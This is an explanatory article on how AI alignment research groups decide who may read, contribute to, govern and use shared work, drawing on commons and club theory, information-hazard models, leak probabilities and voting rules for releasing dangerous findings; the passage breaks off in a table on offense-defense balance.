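# Membership and Access Rules for Collaborative AI Alignment Research

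## What membership and access rules decide

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with human values. Much of this work happens in groups that share it under common rules about who may see the group's findings, who may add to them, who runs the group, and who may use its models and data. Deciding who gets access is hardest when a finding is both useful and risky. Suppose a researcher working alone on how language models behave on inputs unlike their training data finds a training method that gives excellent results on tests of helpfulness and honesty. The method also makes models far more capable. With it, a small model from the researcher's workstation predicts text better than a well-known commercial one. Other alignment researchers might need the method, and somebody ought to check it, but people who want more powerful AI and don't care about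 alignment could use it immediately. The researcher must decide whom to tell, without any trusted contacts in the field.

The case is hypothetical and comes from a proposal for a private sharing system among alignment researchers. Publishing the method would reach all the useful readers but also all the dangerous ones. A letter to an AI company's safety team would reach experts, but they work alongside the people building the company's next model. A closed group of alignment researchers might be the best audience, if one exists and admits strangers. Saying nothing would prevent a leak, but nobody else would find out whether the method works.

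Definitions of alignment vary in breadth. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) uses a broad one, which covers any effort to fit an AI system's behaviour to human intentions and values. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) separates alignment from AI safety. It defines safety as the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, including law and organisational practice, and alignment as the technical problem of keeping very capable systems acceptable even in the worst case. Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in university groups, at non-profits such as Redwood Research, and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and some work alone. AI agents now do part of the work too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized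 Alignment Failures* (2026) set them to work on ten known failures and compared them with 28 experienced human researchers. The results cover only tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but a group deciding who may contribute now has to consider software as well as people.

### Four layers of access

A research collective is a group of people or organisations that share research work under common rules, such as a forum, a consortium, a foundation or a restricted mailing list. It can grant four permissions separately, and these are the layers of access:

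- to read the collective's work;
- to contribute, for example by posting, commenting or submitting papers and code;
- to govern, which means selecting content or members, or setting the rules;
- to use restricted models, data or equipment.

A membership rule settles who may contribute or govern. An access rule settles who may read the work or use the restricted resources.

Most collectives are open in some ways and closed in others. Anyone can read arXiv, the free archive where researchers post papers, usually before a journal or conference has reviewed them, but submissions are restricted. In October 2026, Boboris (2026) announced a tighter limit on submissions in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The limit is now two new papers per person per month, and volunteer moderators help to decide what appears. Anyone may also read the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field,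 but only a small membership may post without review.

A single organisation can also offer the same permission on different terms, depending on how long the work lasts. Apart Research's *About* page describes weekend research sprints that are open to anyone and have drawn more than 8,700 participants. The non-profit's fellowship, which supports longer projects, has taken only a little over 100 researchers.

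The layer of use matters more in AI than in most fields because experiments on large models are expensive. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service. Anyone with suitable hardware can already run the company's Inkling models because it has released their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only applicants the company chooses receive the credits.

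Permission to read research can also be granted in degrees. Navaie proposes four levels: full publication, publication with the dangerous details removed, controlled access, and delayed release. Controlled access means sharing material only with vetted parties under stated conditions. Vetting means checking a person's or organisation's record, identity or trustworthiness before granting access. Delayed release resembles an embargo, a period with a fixed end during which members may know something that the public may not. But Navaie would let a group hold material back until the risk has fallen, which may never happen. The proposal therefore requires the group to name in advance a date or condition for reviewing the decision.

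### Danger, quality and control

Dual-use research produces results that can be used both to protect and to harm. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The two often go together, but telling one more person about a dual-use method adds little hazard if every laboratory already knows it, and much more if it is a lone researcher's unpublished work.

Alignment work is prone to dual use because it can't be cleanly separated from work on capabilities (what a system can do). The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program that its programmer intends to win. If the program wins more often, it is both better aligned and more capable. The post also cites debate, a technique that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018 to improve safety, which improved image classification accuracy as well.

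The best-known dispute of this kind is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Another replied that RLHF had improved the underlying model only modestly, and that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. Both are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and a group that must soon decide whether to publish has to do so without knowing which is right.

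Tighter rules on who can read research reduce the risk of a leak. Conjecture, an alignment company, reasons in its internal policy on hazardous information that telling anyone gives the information more opportunities to spread. It also acknowledges there that alignment needs coordination, that coordination needs shared information, and that an organisation that hides work from its own managers cannot tell whether the work is useful. Outsiders may lose more than insiders. The forum post *Has private AGI research made independent safety research…* suggests that independent researchers might fall behind because they rely on old knowledge as companies and institutes stop publishing. The worry is reasonable, but the post poses it as a question and does not measure the effect.

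Secrecy also protects only against people who are denied access. Ball and Hackemann worry that governments and the companies that train large models could use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. An access rule that admitted only vetted staff of large AI companies would keep alignment methods away from hobbyists but leave them available to some of the actors Ball and Hackemann fear.

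Quality control is mostly a matter of managing the limited attention of readers and moderators, which poor work uses up. Demand on that attention can grow quickly. Boboris reports that submissions to the archive rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when there were also almost 9,000 support tickets, and attributes the growth partly to AI writing and research tools. A cap on submissions per person gives moderators time, but it is crude. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit and that the hours volunteers can spare now determine how much science enters the record. The objection has force, because the cap delays a person with five good papers but not a thousand people who each submit two bad ones.

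Selecting people by their record, or on a member's recommendation, can separate good work from bad more finely than a quota, but it tends to miss able people who have no record yet or whose work looks strange to existing members. This is a serious problem in alignment, where outsiders need to try to refute claims of safety. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Still, outside checking looks uncommon, and a group that limits who can read its work has fewer people who could do it.

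Capture means that a collective comes to serve a funder, company or inner circle instead of its stated purpose. Alignment research is exposed to capture because AI companies employ many of the researchers who study their products, and the money for independent work often comes from the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, counts employees of the leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the field's funders, and suspects that the wealth of other major donors also depends heavily on AI. A shared source of money does not prove that anyone has bent a conclusion, but it gives a collective good reason to care who chooses its members.

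Tight rules can guard against capture or make it more likely. A collective can limit how many governing seats one company's staff may hold, or require members to declare who pays them. But if existing members pick the new ones, an inner circle can keep choosing people like itself, and outsiders who cannot read the work have little chance of noticing. Navaie sees the same danger in secrecy about hazards, which can become an excuse for withholding anything inconvenient. Navaie suggests a small committee for each restriction, made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and at least one outside expert. The members sign a written case covering who could misuse the material, how much harm is likely, whether milder measures would do, what level of disclosure applies and when to reconsider. A public log names them and records that they have withheld something. If someone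 contests the decision, a second committee reviews it, and at least half of its members must be new. The procedure seems sensible, but Navaie's own trial of the wider code scored eight published papers against a checklist and did not test whether such committees would decide well.

These concerns conflict for a lone researcher. Fear of misuse is a reason to tell very few people about a method. But a method that no outsider has checked may be worthless, and if the few people who hear of it all work for one company, that company gains a lead over everyone else.

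### What the evidence can show

Theory comes mainly from work on clubs, leaks and knowledge commons, which are pools of knowledge or data that a community governs by shared rules. A model can show what follows from its assumptions, for instance that a larger group has more people to check its work and more people who might leak it, but working out which effect is larger in a given group requires numbers that the model can't supply.

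Statistical studies can compare online communities before and after they changed who could take part. They measure outcomes such as the volume and quality of contributions, which are relevant to quality control but hardly at all to dangerous knowledge. It is also hard to establish what a rule change caused, since communities often tighten their rules in response to an existing problem.

Case studies from open-source software and the sciences show how actual rules work, including who votes and what happens when a member breaks a confidence. However, the collectives available for study tend to be those that survived. The stakes also differ, because developers can repair a software flaw after a leak, but nobody can recall a training method once it is public.

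The alignment field's own record is the most relevant evidence but also the most limited, since it covers few organisations over few years and comes mostly from the organisations themselves. The benefits of secrecy are especially hard to confirm, because outsiders cannot tell whether keeping something secret prevented a disaster.

No known study has randomly assigned alignment researchers to groups with different membership rules and compared the results. The nearest experiment comes from programming. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a company that runs coding contests, to write an algorithm for annotating gene sequences. They randomly assigned participants to groups for two weeks. In the open group, everyone could inspect each solution as soon as it was submitted. In the closed group,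 participants could see only one another's scores and ranks. Another group switched from closed to open halfway through.

| Result | Open group | Closed group |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 244 | 245 |
| Share who submitted anything | 14% | 19% |
| Submissions per active participant | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Hours worked, by participants' own report | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Distinct technical approaches | 19 | 27 |
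| Median final score | 11 | 13 |
| Best final score | 100 | 71 |

Openness produced the better algorithm, although people worked harder and tried more approaches under secrecy. An earlier working paper on the experiment, Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, attributes the open group's higher average performance to its concentration on the most successful approaches. The gain was among the stronger entries, as the open group's median was slightly lower.

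These results come from only one group per regime, so chance differences in who was in each group could explain part of the gap. The rewards also differed. In the closed group, the whole weekly prize of $1,000 went to the five best solutions, while in the open group half of it went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, concludes that this makes causal claims difficult, and Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that openness would produce better results elsewhere. The experiment also varied what participants could read once they were inside, not who could join, and it used a problem where a leak would have harmed nobody.

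## What commons and club theory say about a group's size and limits

People who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal have long had to decide who may join them. If anyone may fish, each fisher keeps their whole catch while everyone bears the loss of stock. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected cases of users who had managed such resources themselves, although many scholars had concluded that only private ownership or state control could prevent ruin. She looked for the rules that separated the successes from the failures.

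### Ostrom's design principles

No particular rule did. As Ostrom recounts in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), the cases contained 27 kinds of boundary rule alone, based on residence, membership of organisations, personal attributes and so on, and the rules that went with success varied from site to site. Ostrom gave up the search for a best rule and looked instead for broader features that long-lived arrangements shared and failed ones lacked. The result was a list of eight design principles. Five of them bear most directly on research collectives:

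- Clear boundaries: users know who is entitled to use the resource and where the resource ends.
- Collective choice: most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in making and changing them.
- Monitoring: those who watch the users and the state of the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Graduated sanctions: a first offence brings a very light penalty, and repeated offences bring heavier ones.
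- Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.

The others are that rules should suit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits, that governments should recognise the users' right to make rules, and that users of a resource that is part of a larger system should organise in nested layers.

Most of this applies easily to a research forum. Moderators who can only ignore an offence or expel the offender will probably ignore too much, whereas a warning followed by a temporary loss of posting rights lets them respond to small offences. Escalating penalties are poorly suited to leaks of dangerous findings, since the first offence may do all the harm.

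The evidence for the list is fairly good. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies that had evaluated the principles and found the principles well supported. Ostrom, citing an earlier version of the review, reports that about two-thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems had most of the features and failed ones did not. Some of the negative findings came from very rigid readings of the principles. But the studies mostly compare existing cases, and communities that were already cooperative might have found it easier both to survive and to set up monitors and courts.

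Laboratory experiments give stronger evidence about causes. Ostrom and colleagues gave groups of eight people tokens to divide between a fixed-return investment and a shared resource that suffered from overuse. A group did best by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. Game theory predicted 64, and players who could not communicate put in even more. Talking face to face raised earnings substantially, although nobody could enforce a promise. When players could fine one another but not talk, they fined so often that the cost outweighed the gain. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum. These groups chose to use fines, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

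### What runs short when the resource is knowledge

A fishery needs a boundary because a fish that one boat takes is gone for the others. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom sorts goods by how much one person's use leaves for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. Like a fishery, knowledge is hard to close off, but a thousand people can read a proof without using it up, so Ostrom classes it as a public good, alongside national defence and weather forecasts. If a group manages to keep its findings secret, they become more like a theatre or a private club, where it is easy to keep people out and each user takes little from the others.

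Depletion therefore gives a collective no reason to stop anyone reading. It may have other reasons, such as danger, but it has to argue for them separately, because the argument for limiting access to a fishery doesn't apply. The legal scholars Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg, in *Knowledge Commons* (2018), expect problems other than overuse. People may produce too little knowledge because others can benefit without contributing, or a piece of knowledge may be of little use until several people work on it together.

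The resources that do run short are those people need to make and check knowledge. In *Governing Knowledge Commons*, Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison draw on their case studies to list attention, time, labour and funding, and add that members also compete for credit and status. In an alignment collective, the clearest example is reviewers' attention, but computing power is also scarce. A cluster supplies a fixed number of processor-hours a week, so a boundary around it has much the same justification as a boundary around a fishery.

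Trust is scarce in a different sense. Relying on a colleague's discretion doesn't use trust up, and may even strengthen it. But trust usually depends on people knowing each other, and a group adds members faster than its members get to know each other. A group of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to know each other, and a group of thirty has 435. A collective can ignore this if it shares only finished papers, but not if it shares unpublished and possibly dangerous results.

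The limit on size therefore differs between layers of access. *What's the return?*, an essay on the open-access publisher Open Library of Humanities, gives the example of a library with a fixed number of copies, where each person is less likely to find one as more people gain access. Digital access reduces this problem by several orders of magnitude, though not to zero. So a forum can let anyone read and still need a strict limit on who contributes.

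### The Governing Knowledge Commons framework

Ostrom's method needed some adaptation to suit groups that produce what they share. Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017), in *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, point out that people have to create knowledge before they can share it, and that secrecy, law and custom, rather than geography, set its boundaries. The members of a knowledge commons have often come together to create a particular kind of knowledge, so unlike villagers who fish a lake, they help determine what the resource is. For example, a collective that admits only interpretability researchers (who study the internal workings of models) has already decided a good deal about what it will discover.

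The framework is a set of questions for case studies and makes no predictions of its own. A researcher who uses it asks about:

- the background: what law and custom apply, and whether such material is normally patented, copyrighted or open;
- the resources: what members pool, how they create or obtain it, and what skills and technology they need;
- the members: who they are, what roles they have, and how open the group is to each kind of member and to the public;
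- the goals: what the group wants, what stands in its way, and what history its members tell;
- governance: who decides, how they got that position, what the rules and penalties are, which informal norms matter, and how outsiders deal with the group;
- outcomes: what members and others gain, and what costs and risks they bear.

These questions can show differences that the words "open" and "closed" leave out. For example, two forums may both let anyone read but only members post, while members elect the moderators in one and a funder appoints them in the other.

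Strandburg and colleagues find that knowledge commons are generally substantially open in both content and membership. They usually have some limits, such as on who contributes, which contributions enter the shared pool, and who may use the pool or how. These limits often help to solve the problem that made sharing difficult. Of the four layers, contribution and use are the most restricted.

However, part of the openness comes from the choice of cases. Madison and colleagues describe sharing and significant openness as typical of the groups this kind of research covers, so a highly secretive collective would be less likely to appear. By 2017 the two main collections held 26 case studies, including studies of genomic data pools and rare-disease research consortia. Strandburg and colleagues consider the field too diverse for firm conclusions or forceful policy advice. The first collection suggested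 that informal government by trusted leaders was often critical, but in several cases in the second, existing norms, formal rules or a founder who supplied shared infrastructure served the same purpose. This is encouraging for collectives without an obvious leader.

### Buchanan's clubs and the best size

Unlike the principles and the framework, the economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs gives a number of members, under strong assumptions. A club here is a group that shares the cost of something and keeps non-members out. Marciano's *James Buchanan* (2021) explains that Buchanan wanted to show how people could provide shared goods by voluntary agreement, without a government deciding what each should pay.

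The standard example is a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should admit people until the gain from one more equals the added crowding. Suppose the pool costs $10,000 a year, members split the bill equally, and each additional swimmer is a nuisance worth $4 a year to every member. Going from 49 members to 50 saves each existing member $4.08, so the fiftieth is worth admitting. The fifty-first would save each of them only $3.92, so the club should stop at 50. In general, the best size s is where C/s² = k, with C the pool's annual cost and k the annual nuisance to each member from one more swimmer.

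The club also has to decide how big a pool to build. The two decisions affect each other, since a larger pool costs more but fills up less quickly. Buchanan solved for both at once (Essential Scholars, 2023).

*A Journal is a Club* (Potts, Hartley and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to publishing, treating a scholarly journal as a group whose members benefit one another until congestion sets in. *On academic journals as clubs* (2020) describes the related argument that bottlenecks determine a club's best size. Fixed reviewing time is an obvious bottleneck for an alignment forum. Suppose a forum has n members who each submit one draft a month, and its reviewers can handle 40 drafts in a 30-day month. If drafts arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average of 30/(40 − n) days from submission to decision. Suppose also that a draft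 is worth ten points to the forum's readers on the day its author submits it and loses one point for each day of delay.

| Members | Average days to a decision | Total value per month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 170 |
| 29 | 2.7 | 211 |
| 35 | 6 | 140 |
| 37 | 10 | 0 |

The best size is 29. A thirtieth member's draft would be worth 7 points after the wait, but it would delay the other 29 drafts enough to reduce their total value by almost 8. The forum should stop admitting members at that point even though its reviewers still have a quarter of their time free, because when drafts arrive irregularly, delays grow steeply well before capacity runs out.

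The group's size also depends on who controls admission. If anyone may join, and authors value their own drafts on the same scale, people will keep joining until there are 37 members and nobody gains anything from membership. This is the fishery problem again, with reviewers' time in place of fish. Existing members who cared only about their own drafts would make the opposite mistake and admit nobody, because each newcomer slows them down. In Buchanan's club the newcomer's fee compensates them, but a free forum needs another form of compensation, such as asking newcomers to review.

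The answer changes if newcomers also review drafts. *Clubland Revisited*, a working paper written in response to Buchanan, shows that a club often has no best size if its facility can grow with its membership. If the forum doubles its capacity to 80 drafts a month, its best size more than doubles, to about 64, and each draft is worth 8.1 points instead of 7.3. A limit then makes sense only if something else gets worse as membership grows. The working paper mentions each member's influence over decisions, which shrinks as the club grows. Trust may also decline. Marciano reports Buchanan's view that people in small groups adjust to what others do and may follow an ethical rule, while people in large groups treat everyone else as part of the environment and stop contributing. If a collective can recruit enough good reviewers, crowding gives it little reason to keep its contributor list short,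 but it may still want a small circle for confidential work.

### How a vetting test goes wrong

Buchanan's basic model treats all members as alike, whereas a research collective mostly worries about how they differ. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them can do useful work. A test that passes 80% of the able applicants and 10% of the rest would admit 40 able people and 95 others, so fewer than a third of the new members would be able. It would also turn away 10 able people. The less able applicants outnumber the able by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

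The obvious response is to raise the pass mark. The table shows the same test with three pass marks, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Pass mark | Able people admitted | Able people turned away | Others admitted | Able share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (passes 30% of the rest) | 47 | 3 | 285 | 14% |
| Middle (passes 10% of the rest) | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
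| High (passes 2% of the rest) | 26 | 24 | 19 | 58% |

The high mark keeps out 76 more of the unsuitable applicants than the middle one, but also 14 more of the able ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad admission does. If members may only post, a weak one wastes some reviewing time and moderators can remove the posts. If members may read dangerous results, a single careless one could do more harm than excluding all the able applicants whom the test turned away.

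Moderators will tend to set the admission standard too high, because they have to read what weak members write but never see the papers that rejected applicants would have written for the group.

Gathering more information about applicants works better than moving the pass mark. If the collective gives the 135 people who passed at the middle mark a second test, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, it ends up with 32 able members and nine or ten others. That is more able members and fewer others than the high mark produces. A trial period of real work could serve as the second test, but its errors would probably overlap with those of the first, and someone would have to supervise 135 trials.

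The mix of applicants matters as much as the test. If the collective tested only people whom members recommended, and 50 out of 100 of them were able, the original test would admit 40 able people and 5 others. But able people without a recommendation would never be tested, so counts of the test's errors would omit them.

### Who decides what the group is for

All these calculations assume that somebody has already settled the group's purpose. The forum's points measure value to readers, and "able" means able to do whatever the collective wants done. Suppose a company's employees gradually take over the reviewing and begin to reject work that embarrasses the company. The company has then captured the collective, but decisions still take 2.7 days, the boundary is as clear as ever, and the test still passes 80% of the applicants whom the reviewers now regard as able. The main objection to using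 such models to design a membership rule is that none of their numbers change when a group is captured in this way.

One reply is Ostrom's collective-choice principle. If most of the people affected by the rules can change them, they can remove the reviewers. Some evidence suggests that people look after a shared resource better under rules they make themselves. In a field experiment in Colombia that Ostrom describes, people from five villages discussed among themselves how much time to spend in a forest. People from five other villages had a limit imposed on them, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, and they took more from the forest than the first group. Among 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those governed by farmers generally outperformed those run by the government.

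The reply works better for farmers than for alignment researchers. Most people who depend on an irrigation canal live beside it and can attend a meeting. Alignment research affects everyone who uses AI systems or lives with their consequences, and no forum can give them all a vote. Members may also agree on something that harms outsiders. Madison and colleagues warn that companies which pool their patents may collude to limit competition, and that commons governance can produce stagnation as well as innovation. A company could also take over even a fully democratic collective if enough of its employees passed the vetting test. Collective choice therefore protects a group's purpose only if the membership rule prevents one interest from dominating.

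Competition between clubs might provide another safeguard. Leeson's *Government, Clubs, and Constitutions* argues that clubs keep to their own rules because they compete for members, people can choose the clubs that suit them, and someone profits from keeping the rules. The last condition rarely holds for a non-profit forum, and the first two require other clubs that members could join. Researchers who distrust a forum's moderators can easily start another forum, but they can't take their access to a company's restricted models with them.

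## Models of dangerous knowledge, leaks and publication

Reading doesn't use knowledge up, so when a collective limits who can read its work, it is usually because the knowledge could be dangerous. The danger one more reader adds depends on what they would learn, whether they could have learned it anyway, and how many people could already leak it.

### Kinds of information hazard

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts the ways in which true information can cause harm. Many of the categories, such as spoiled film endings, have little to do with research groups, but several do:

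- Data hazard: specific data creates the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- Idea hazard: the general idea is enough, because a capable developer can work out the details. Sometimes it helps just to know that a thing is possible.
- Attention hazard: the facts are already public, but singling out the most potent ones saves an adversary the search.
- Enemy hazard and competitiveness hazard: the information strengthens someone who intends harm, or a rival who may intend none.
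- Development hazard: progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, whoever is competing with whom.

Removing the code from a paper reduces the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard. The lone researcher with the powerful training method could leak useful information just by announcing that a workstation model had beaten a commercial one. Visible secrecy also carries an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A public log of withheld work, like the one Navaie proposes, makes a group more accountable but also reveals that it has something worth finding.

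Besides containing dangerous knowledge, closed meetings may make members more willing to disagree. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Fed adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts. But he also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz on how insiders use access to secrets to gain status and power.

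### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can act alone. Some members overestimate the value of releasing a finding and others underestimate it. The member with the highest estimate is the most likely to release it, and so decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

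One example from Bostrom and colleagues is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it was a mistake.

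Suppose that releasing a finding would do harm, and that each of n people has a probability p of wrongly thinking it would do good. If they judge independently, the chance that nobody makes the mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person releases the finding is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, this is about 18% for 10 people and 87% for 100. The risk rises only because the group is larger, since its members are no more reckless or selfish and their average judgement is no worse.

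The value of p depends on how obvious the harm is. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it (one standard deviation). Each person then has a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and with four people the chance of a release is about 50%.

This matters for access rules because anyone who can read a finding can usually publish it. If a collective reserves publication decisions for a committee of five but lets 100 people read its drafts, then n, the number of people who could publish, is 100.

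### Leaks and the assumption of independence

The same formula gives the chance of a leak if p is the chance that a given member lets a secret out within a year, by accident or on purpose. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses it to estimate how quickly imagined conspiracies would have come to light. The risk grows with time much as it does with the number of members. If p stays constant, ten people keeping a secret for ten years run the same risk as a hundred people keeping it for one year.

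The value of p is hard to pin down. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three secrets that insiders exposed:

| Secret | People counted as knowing | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
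| Flawed forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

These figures are deliberately low. For example, Grimes counted the agency's entire staff as knowing about the surveillance. If only 300 people knew, p would be about 4 in 10,000, and a research group of 100 would have a 4% chance of a leak each year instead of 0.04%. But all three secrets came out, and a sample that included secrets people kept would give a lower p. The cases also involved serious wrongdoing, which gave insiders a reason to talk. Members of a research group may have different reasons, such as wanting credit for a discovery. The formula is therefore better for comparing a group of 10 with a group of 100 than for predicting either group's chance of a leak.

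The original equations also let the chance of exposure fall over time as the people involved died or dropped out. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, so the total chance of exposure never falls. A collective should likewise count its former members, since people who leave still know what they read.

Both uses of the formula assume that people act independently. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) concedes that real decision-makers probably have overlapping information. When members share the same blind spots, a larger group adds little risk. Suppose nine dangerous findings in ten look so alarming that no member would release them, while the tenth looks harmless and each member has a 20% chance of releasing it. The average p is still 2%, but the chance that someone releases a given finding is 9% in a group of 10 and only 10% in a group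 of 100.

Dependence can also raise the risk. People may guard a secret less carefully if they think many others know it, or publish because they expect someone else to do so first. If doubling a group from 10 to 20 also doubled each member's p from 2% to 4%, the risk would rise from 18% to 56%, whereas the formula with a constant p gives 33%.

### Vetoes, votes and referees

Requiring everyone's consent guards against dangerous releases, but the group then publishes too little because its most pessimistic member can block any paper. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. By the same formula, if each of 100 members independently has a 2% chance of mistaking a safe paper for a dangerous one, the group will block about 87% of its safe papers.

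The table compares several rules for a group of five, assuming that each member misjudges 20% of harmful findings and 20% of useful ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful findings released | Useful findings withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can release | 67% | 0.03% |
| One chosen person decides | 20% | 20% |
| Three of five must agree to release | 6% | 6% |
| Four of five must agree to release | 0.7% | 26% |
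| Any member can block | 0.03% | 67% |

If releasing a harmful finding is as bad as withholding a useful one, and the two kinds of finding are equally common, a simple majority is best. Requiring four votes becomes better when a harmful release is more than 4 times as bad as withholding a useful finding, and a veto becomes better when it is more than 64 times as bad. A veto therefore makes sense for findings that could lead to catastrophe but is a poor rule for ordinary papers.

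Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone hold back enough to cancel the bias. One of several methods they describe is for members to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though they may still disagree afterwards, and sharing the evidence may itself be dangerous.

People who can't consult one another can each require a higher estimated value before releasing a finding. In a model where the true value of a release and each person's error have equal variance, someone deciding alone should release if their estimate is above zero. If two people could release it, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and if four could, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, objects to informal discussions that treat the unilateralist's curse as affecting all agents, however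 rational. The objection is fair, but setting the right threshold requires guessing how many other people hold the same finding, and a lone researcher may have no idea.

The remaining option is for members to keep their own opinions but defer to a vote, an existing institution or one person. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, although the group would then depend on that person's judgement. A majority vote did better in the paper's five-person simulation. Researchers in American microbiology set a precedent for collective restraint in 1974, when they agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA (combining genetic material from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

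In one version of the rule that one person decides, that person is a neutral referee. The referee is no more accurate than a member unless they know more or have less at stake. A referee mainly helps against errors that members share. If all five members want credit for a discovery, their votes will lean towards publishing, while an outsider's might not. Bostrom and colleagues mention a group of journals that agreed to screen papers for potential misuse and seek outside advice, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers. But a referee has to learn the secret to judge it, so one more person knows it. A wide public vote would effectively release the finding. The 2013 version of their paper suggests that insiders could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew about it.

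None of these remedies prevents accidents or stops a member who ignores the vote. They may also silence people who ought to speak. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, emphasizes the admission by Bostrom and colleagues that conformity might not have improved history. But they also say that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, whereas science now rewards people for being first.

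A more serious objection for research collectives, raised in the 2013 version, is that conformity helps already powerful groups stick together. If a company had captured a collective, a habit of deferring to the majority would keep the remaining independent members quiet. The principle is persuasive for a dangerous technical method, which nobody can take back once it is out, but much less so for evidence of the group's own misconduct. A collective that adopts the principle should exempt reports of wrongdoing.

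### When publication helps defenders

The examples so far have been releases assumed to be harmful, but often the same paper would help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side gains more.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. It helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where people are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. The zone depends on what a group publishes. An original insight helps strong teams that narrowly missed it, code helps weaker ones, and a model's weights help those who can't afford to train it. How much publication helps defenders also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective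 one exists, and how easily it can spread.

Researchers often argue that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group could use the others as an excuse to publish.

Their main target is an analogy with computer security, where researchers usually warn the software's maker about a flaw and later publish it. In 2019 OpenAI borrowed that field's language when it delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. Critics borrowed from the same field to argue for faster release, and two master's students at Brown University published a replication to show how easily an attacker could make one. Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison is misleading:

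| | Software flaw | Misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, as flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some could rebuild a published model, but few could have the original insight |
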